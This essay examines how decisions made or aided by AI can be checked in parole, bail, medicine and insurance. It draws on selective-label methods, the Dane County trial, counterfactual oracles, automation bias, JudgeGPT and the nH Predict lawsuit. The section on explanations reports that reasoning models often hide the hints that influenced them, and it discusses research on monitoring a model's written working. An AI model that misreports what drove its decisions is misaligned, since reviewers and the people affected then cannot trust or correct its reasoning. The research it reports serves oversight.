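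They made use of two facts about courts, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Louisiana's parole board also assigns its members at random, so a similar board could make the same kind of comparison:

1. Two members each decide 100 applications. The lenient member releases 40 people and the strict member releases 20.
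2. The AI ranks the lenient member's 40 by risk and refuses the 20 it considers most dangerous.
3. The board knows how all 40 behaved, so it also knows how the AI's remaining 20 behaved.
4. If two of the AI's 20 offended, compared with four of the strict member's 20, the AI seems to have chosen better while releasing the same number.

In practice the board would need many more cases than this. The method also cannot test an AI that would release someone whom even the lenient member refused.

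Decision-makers may also know things that are not in the file. A parole board member might release one man because he spoke about his victim with obvious remorse, and refuse another whose file is identical. An AI that learned from the first man's success would expect the second to succeed too. When judges have such information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers for certain comparisons. Some researchers have instead filled in missing outcomes by assuming that a person whom several decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. For a parole board, that assumption would hide any mistake that all its members share.

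Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it. To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges. Suppose that, among low-risk defendants, judges who release 70% see 10% of them misbehave, those who release 80% see 11%, and those who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line through these points gives an estimate of 13% for a judge who released everyone. No judge did release everyone, so the 13% is an extrapolation, but the researchers got similar results when they stopped at the most lenient judge's release rate and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants.

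They estimated that overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have. In a survey, these better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A judge may therefore know something useful that the algorithm does not, but few of these judges made good use of such information.

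### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized test of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either a *signature bond*, which releases people on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release.

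*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. In an early analysis of 1,891 people, the researchers found that the score had little overall effect. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people whose scores they did not see, and to 705 of the 948 whose scores they did.

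Random assignment also helps with the missing outcomes, because about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges gave some of these people signature bonds, and the court could see that they committed no crime. Judges demanded cash from the rest unnecessarily. So if one group has a larger share of people who got signature bonds and committed no crime, its share with unnecessary cash bail must be smaller by about as much. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in unnecessary bail between the groups, though not how common it was in either one.

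In Imai and colleagues' figures, for example, the share of people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes reduced the judges' mistakes by about 1.7 points. By the same calculation for violent crimes, mistakes rose by about 2 points.

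Differences this small could easily be due to chance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant improvement in the judges' accuracy, but their decisions matched the recommendations in 75.5% of cases when they could see them, compared with 69.9% when they could not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

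A judge made every decision in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how well the score would have done alone. When the judge agreed with the formula's recommendation, following the formula would have led to the same decision. Among people whose scores the judge did not see, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court knows how they behaved. The judge demanded cash from another 89 for whom the formula recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved on a signature bond, so the bounds have to allow for every possibility, although comparing the two randomised groups narrows them.

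Even so, the bounds showed that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary demands for cash more often than the judges' decisions did. Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the judges did better even if an unnecessary demand for cash was only 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a violent crime. For any new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found in the version published in 2025 that an unnecessary demand had to be at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime before the judges were clearly better. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the result for any new crime was inconclusive.

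This seems to conflict with the study of overrides, but the two make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of the people whose scores the judge did not see, while the judge required it from 25% of them. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. Dane County might get much better results from the same score by recommending cash bail less often.

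Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges'. But Llama 3 is an old model by 2026 standards, and it was given only 12 facts about each person, whereas the AI in the parole example has more information than the board. The analysis covers only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

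Their definition of a correct decision has a limit that matters for parole. It counts cash bail as correct if the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended on bail. By the same definition, a parole board that accurately forecast that a man would hit somebody outside prison would be correct to refuse him, even though he might hit a cellmate instead and the refusal would then only change who got hurt.

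### Forecasts that bring about their own outcomes

A wrong decision to withdraw life support can produce evidence that it was right. Suppose an AI predicts that 300 of 1,000 patients in comas will never recover, and doctors withdraw life support from all 300. Even if 60 of them would have recovered with more time, all 300 die, so every prediction appears correct. The 60 wrong predictions are counted as successes, whereas a wrongful refusal of parole only leaves the AI's prediction about the prisoner untested.

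If a hospital's doctors have always withdrawn life support from patients with a particular pattern on a brain scan, none of those patients will have recovered. An AI trained on the hospital's records would learn that patients with this pattern can't recover, when they may have died only because doctors withdrew life support.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can even become more accurate by one common measure while it harms patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts from the growth rate of a tumour whether a patient will live another six months, and then treats only patients with a good forecast. People with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, so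 they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would help most.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast ones live six months when the hospital treats everyone. If it stops treating the patients with fast tumours, only 20 of them live that long. The model's *AUC* is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so the model looks more accurate even though 20 more patients die within six months.

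A different check, calibration, would catch the problem in this example. A model is *calibrated* if, among the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. The model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survived, so it is no longer calibrated. But van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a helpful model also loses calibration. If doctors respond to a predicted heart attack by giving a drug that prevents it, fewer patients have heart attacks than the model predicted. They also prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it has changed nothing, so it was not useful for making decisions.

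This makes the coma example especially worrying. An AI that had learned the doctors' old habit would be perfectly calibrated for patients with that brain scan, since none had recovered before the AI was used and none would recover afterward. The hospital would learn more by copying Dane County and showing doctors the forecasts in only half the cases, chosen at random. It would then compare recovery rates between the two halves instead of counting how many forecasts came true. If fewer patients recovered when doctors saw the forecasts, the forecasts would be doing harm. But if doctors withdrew life support out of habit in both halves, the comparison would not reveal their mistakes.

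### Predicting what a patient would want

Even a correct forecast of recovery would not settle what the hospital should do, because some patients would refuse to live with a severe disability and others would accept it. When patients cannot speak for themselves, a relative or other representative often has to decide under the standard of *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would choose if able to, and a moral claim, that others should follow that choice. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, relatives often get the factual question wrong, and many find answering it distressing.

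In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. The patient can no longer confirm or correct this prediction.

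Critics object that the choice should rest on the patient's own values, not on those of people who share her age or religion. If 70% of similar people would refuse a ventilator, that figure would be the same whether or not she would refuse one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor tailored to the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, which criticises the idea, describes it as a language model trained further on material the patient had left behind, such as social media posts. That answers part of the objection, since a different person would have written different posts. But people rarely post about ventilators, so the model would still have to infer a great deal.

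Such a prediction is much harder to verify. Researchers could ask 200 healthy volunteers what they would want if they were ill, then compare their answers with the model's predictions. If 160 matched, the model would be 80% accurate at predicting what healthy people say about an imagined illness, but someone who is actually ill may feel differently.

Researchers could instead question patients who had recovered, but they would face the problem of selective labels again. If the model predicted that a patient would refuse treatment and the doctors followed the prediction, she probably died. Most survivors would be people who were treated because the model predicted they would want it or because the doctors chose to treat them anyway, and being alive and well may affect what they say they would have wanted. The family of a patient who died could disagree with the prediction, but families are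 often wrong too, so the disagreement would not show who was mistaken.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal for oracles, AIs that only answer questions, deals with one of these problems: a forecast that changes the outcome it is about. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. Somebody asks for a forecast of a quantity F that a computer can later measure, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
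2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. They call this an *erasure*. The computer waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for being close to it.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and the system switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise. S scores the estimate F against the outcome o, using a rule such as −(F − o)² that gives the highest average reward for an honest estimate. Since only unread answers are scored, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating the reader, provided it cannot manipulate the computer that scores it.

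Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. A company that would have earned 6 with no public prediction earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it predicted what companies would earn if nobody saw the predictions.

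That can be an advantage. Suppose an oracle predicts that the man of 61 will break his brother-in-law's nose, so the board releases him on condition that he live elsewhere, and no quarrel takes place. An ordinary track record would count the forecast as a false alarm, and an AI trained on such records might learn to stop giving useful warnings. A counterfactual oracle would not be penalized, because it isn't scored on answers that the board reads.

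But the proposal does not supply missing outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must try the treatment when an erasure occurs, or there will be no result to score the forecast against. For parole, that means releasing the applicant. If erasures occurred in 1% of 10,000 applications a year, the board would have to release 100 people without reading the forecasts about them, which raises the same moral objection as releasing 60 by lot. In the hospital, doctors would have to continue life support whenever an erasure occurred. If they followed their old habits instead, the oracle would learn to predict those habits.

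After an erasure, the board also could not ask a second oracle about the same applicant. The first oracle might then predict what would happen once the board had read the second oracle's answer, so its forecast would again depend on the board reading a forecast.

These conditions are easiest to meet for questions that come up often, have answers a computer can check within days, and can go without a forecast with little harm. A company could hide one in a hundred of its daily sales forecasts and lose almost nothing. A parole board might wait years to learn whether someone offends, and under instruction B no computer could measure whether a release had served the interests of justice. For a single patient on life support, the hospital has to choose between using the forecast and testing it, because the forecast is scored only if the system hides it from the doctors, who then have to decide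 without it.

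## Whether reviewers can tell when a decision is wrong

When no one can tell from the outcome whether a decision was right, institutions usually have a person check it. A board member reads the AI's decision before it takes effect, or an appeal panel reads it afterwards. European law requires reviewers to have the authority and competence to change a decision, but a reviewer with both may still not recognise a wrong one.

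To correct a wrong decision, a reviewer has to notice that the case needs a second look, find the mistake, and be willing and able to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI decides 200 of 10,000 applications wrongly. The board's reviewers notice something odd in half of the 200, find the mistake in half of those, and overrule the AI in 80% of the cases where they find it, so they correct 40. If the board gave them complete freedom to overrule the AI, they would correct 50. If they instead noticed something odd in all 200, they would correct 80.

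Wrong decisions are difficult to notice when the AI is nearly always right. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. A reviewer who doubts 70% of the wrong decisions and only 10% of the right ones would doubt 140 wrong decisions and 980 right ones. If she overruled the AI whenever she had doubts, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 200 to 1,040. To do more good than harm this way, she would have to doubt fewer than 140 of the 9,800 right decisions. Otherwise she would need to re-examine the decisions she doubts and separate the real mistakes from the false alarms, which is hard if the AI understands the applicants better than she does.

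### Experts who receive wrong advice

Some of the clearest evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give experts wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers chose a rating to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

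The least experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions helped radiologists, so wrong suggestions caused only part of the gap. Still, the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

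A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

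People also make the opposite mistake of trusting an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists real AI predictions and found that their diagnoses did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though it had looked at the same X-ray.

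*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the record of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm.

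Some review may still be useful despite these averages. A tenth of those bail judges beat the algorithm, and reviewers in an experiment may take less care than they would with a real patient or prisoner. However, the mammography experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because almost a third of the main set of suggestions were wrong. A board member whose AI is wrong about one applicant in 50 would have far fewer chances to learn that she should doubt it. She may also have little time. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said that people who review automated decisions to close Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

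### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies. Green found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests people can't. He also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising systems that nobody effectively checks.

A parole board might want to buy an AI that critics consider unreliable. If the law allows the purchase as long as a board member has the final say, the board only has to assign a member to sign the decisions. Nobody has to show that the AI works or that the member catches its mistakes. If the board later learns that harmless people stayed in prison, the supplier can say its product only gave advice, and the board can blame the member who signed.

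It is harder to show that oversight rules legitimise bad systems than that reviewers miss mistakes, because one would have to know which systems governments would have rejected without the reassurance of the rules. Some governments would probably have bought the same software and used it without any reviewer. Green does not propose removing reviewers. In the 2022 version of the paper, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

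The board could produce such evidence by planting mistakes. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The board could mix 50 invented files containing mistakes into a year's work and count how many its reviewers corrected. If they corrected 20, their true correction rate for mistakes of that kind would probably be between 26% and 55%. The board could also record how many mistakes reviewers noticed but left alone, which would show whether they needed better information or more freedom to disagree. But the board can only plant mistakes that somebody has thought of and knows to be mistakes, so a reviewer who spots every misread criminal record may still miss a subtle error in a forecast.

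### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a large experiment in which judges in Pakistan used AI in their ordinary work. The researchers worked with the country's judiciary to build an assistant, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, retrieves the ten most relevant passages and cites them in its answer so that the judge can check them. Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges to verify the references, and the judges made the decisions themselves.

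The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of all those in the country, into three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on using it in their work
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT

The lectures greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who attended them logged in about 56 times and sent 212 requests, while those who took the general course logged in about ten times and sent 25. The lectures also led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where an invented answer is more likely and harder to check.

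Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. Official records give totals only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and its lectures in early 2024. They estimated that a district with a typical share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This comparison is less direct than one between individual judges, and it covers only one year after the training.

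The quality of the decisions is much less certain. One measure the researchers used, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, fell by less than 1% of the average rate in districts with more trained judges, and the fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Higher courts may take years to decide whether these rulings were wrong, so the researchers could not yet count reversals. A lower appeal rate could also mean that losing parties found better-written judgments more convincing, or harder to attack, even when the result was wrong.

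They also examined about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted during their courses. An AI compared judgments the same judge had written before and after the training on clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It preferred the later judgment about 59% of the time for judges who received the tool and its lectures, compared with 42% for the group without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared judgments without knowing which was which agreed with the AI about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the writing improved. But a well-argued judgment can still accept a false witness statement, and nobody retried the cases to see whether the right side had won.

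In the judges' recorded conversations with JudgeGPT, nearly 60% of requests were for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the AI to assess what the right decision was, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much input from them. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. That describes most requests fairly, but one in five is a large share when people's liberty and property are at stake.

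The trial did not measure whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Given their workload, they probably had little time to look for them. The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. A version of the trial with planted errors could show how many reached the final judgment, but planting them in live cases would be ethical only if they were corrected before the judge ruled.

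### Whether explanations help

An explanation of an AI's decision might make a reviewer suspicious, show her where the mistake is, and give her grounds to overrule the AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients who had trouble breathing. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the AI also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it.

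The researchers also gave the clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points. It still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians could see the highlighted images, even though these pointed to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis and so should have exposed the bias. The difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance. Written reasons might be easier to judge than a coloured patch on an X-ray, but they help only if they accurately describe what the AI did.

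A *faithful explanation* states what produced the decision, whether or not that was a good reason. If the parole AI refused the 61-year-old man because his crime had made headlines, a faithful explanation would give that as the reason, and the board could overrule the refusal at once. If the AI instead wrote that he might quarrel with his sister's husband, the board might check the living arrangements, find that the two men would share a house, and approve the refusal, even though the risk of a quarrel, however real, had played no part in the decision.

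*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether the working that reasoning models write out before they answer shows what influenced the answer. Researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its working mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

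These are old models by 2026 standards, and the hints were simple enough to use without any working. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's written working reveals more when the model can't do the task without it. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that people or programs detected misbehaviour much better when they could read a model's working than when they saw only its actions and final answer. They considered most leading models fairly easy to monitor this way, though not perfectly so.

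Both findings may hold for a parole AI. Forecasting a quarrel from hundreds of facts about two men might take many steps, and the AI's written working might reveal a mistake in one. A preference for refusing notorious prisoners is more like the hint, because the AI needs no working to apply it and could follow it without mentioning it. The problem remains in more recent models, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of how it reported its work.

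Eric Posner raised the same difficulty in his lecture at the University of Chicago Law School. An AI can produce plausible legal arguments, he said, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for its decisions. He also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them. AI models learn law largely from the public justifications, which he called the official story. A model could therefore write the kind of opinion a good judge would write, and a reviewer who knows what good opinions look like would see nothing wrong.

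Appeal courts have long worked with this gap in human judges. They usually ask whether the stated reasons support the result, and rarely try to discover what moved the judge. With an AI, the board can do a little more by taking 100 refusals, removing the main stated reason from each file and running the AI again. If the AI still refused 70 of the applicants, those reasons had not been necessary for its decisions. They might still have been faithful, because a prisoner can have two faults that would each justify refusal, so the test would only identify cases for the board to examine more closely.

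### The lawsuit over nH Predict

An appeal relies on the person harmed by a mistake to notice it. A prisoner or patient has a strong motive to complain and may know facts that are missing from the file. American health insurance shows that appeals can achieve a lot for the people who file them but reveal little about those who don't.

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes a lawsuit filed in November 2023. According to the complaint, the program compares each patient with a database of six million others to estimate a length of stay and a discharge date. The families of two dead patients claim that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment for care their doctors considered necessary.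 They also allege that naviHealth disciplined or fired employees who departed from the estimates and told staff not to show the program's reports to patients or doctors.

One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care while a physical therapist's notes still described weak and paralysed muscles. The company rejected his appeal, and he paid about $150,000 for care until he died the following year. The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke. An appeal extended his covered stay from 20 days to 40, but his doctor had recommended 100.

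UnitedHealth disputes the claims. A naviHealth spokesman said the program was only a guide to the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed the government's criteria and the terms of the plan, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. More recently, the company said the algorithm does not dictate how long patients can stay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*.

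The central question in court is whether people really made the decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal law ruled out several of the families' claims, but he let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Its plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the company then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named patients, and that the court refused.

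In that order, issued in March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and whether anyone designed the program to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program, but it does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules. The court did not decide whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case. It also has not had to decide whether a doctor who signs whatever the program recommends has made the decision that the contract promised.

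As of early October 2026, the court has not ruled on the allegations or allowed the families to sue on behalf of other patients. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask for that permission and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may have changed. On 1 September, the court gave the families another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Georgetown Law's case list shows a further scheduling order on 18 September.

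### The people who do not appeal

The lawsuit is best known for its claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If UnitedHealth refused 10,000 patients, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals could all have been right or all have been wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

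The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility. The lawsuit mainly concerns a related decision, how long insurers pay once a patient is there. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. Among appealed refusals issued by naviHealth, 97% were reversed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

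Out of 1,000 refusals, 95% of 180 appeals would be 171 reversals. Two very different situations could produce that result:

- Insurers wrongly refuse 950 patients, and every patient is equally likely to appeal. Then 171 of the 950 appeal, as do nine of the 50 whom the insurers rightly refused.
- Insurers wrongly refuse 400 patients, who are much more likely to appeal. Then 171 of the 400 appeal, as do nine of the other 600.

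The insurers' records would look the same in both situations, although the error rate is 95% in the first and 40% in the second. The second is plausible because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But the patients with the strongest cases might also be the least able to appeal, such as someone with dementia who has no family nearby. The reversal rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the error rate among people who did not appeal.

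A reversal does not always prove that the refusal was wrong, either. The doctor may have sent better records, or the insurer may have found it cheaper to pay than to argue. An insurer that reverses 99.7% of appealed refusals is barely distinguishing good appeals from bad ones. A failed appeal also does not prove that the refusal was right, as Lokken's family would argue. Even so, the HHS Office of Inspector General had good reason to conclude that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and to worry about the refusals nobody appealed.

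It is also hard to say how far nH Predict was responsible. The court's order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but this doesn't separate the program's effect from that of the company's other practices. According to Becker's, naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict for either. If that is true, something else must explain those refusals. The AHA, an association of hospitals, reports that insurers as a whole reversed only 36% and 43% of appealed refusals for these two kinds of facility, respectively. Reversal rates therefore vary greatly with the kind of care, whatever software is involved.

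Reviewers can measure the error rate directly by checking a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed them. The inspector general's office reported in 2018 that Medicare Advantage insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed refusals over three years, but people had appealed only about 1% of refusals. In 2022 it published a review of a random sample of refused requests from one week in 2019, and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. The two studies covered different years and partly different kinds of refusal, so the gap between them isn't exact, but it shows how misleading it would have been to apply the 75% to all refusals.

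A parole board's random audits should therefore include refusals that nobody appealed, as well as releases, because a prisoner whom the AI wrongly releases will not appeal. Even a perfect appeal panel may not help a patient on life support. The patient cannot file an appeal, and a relative's appeal comes too late if the doctors have already acted.
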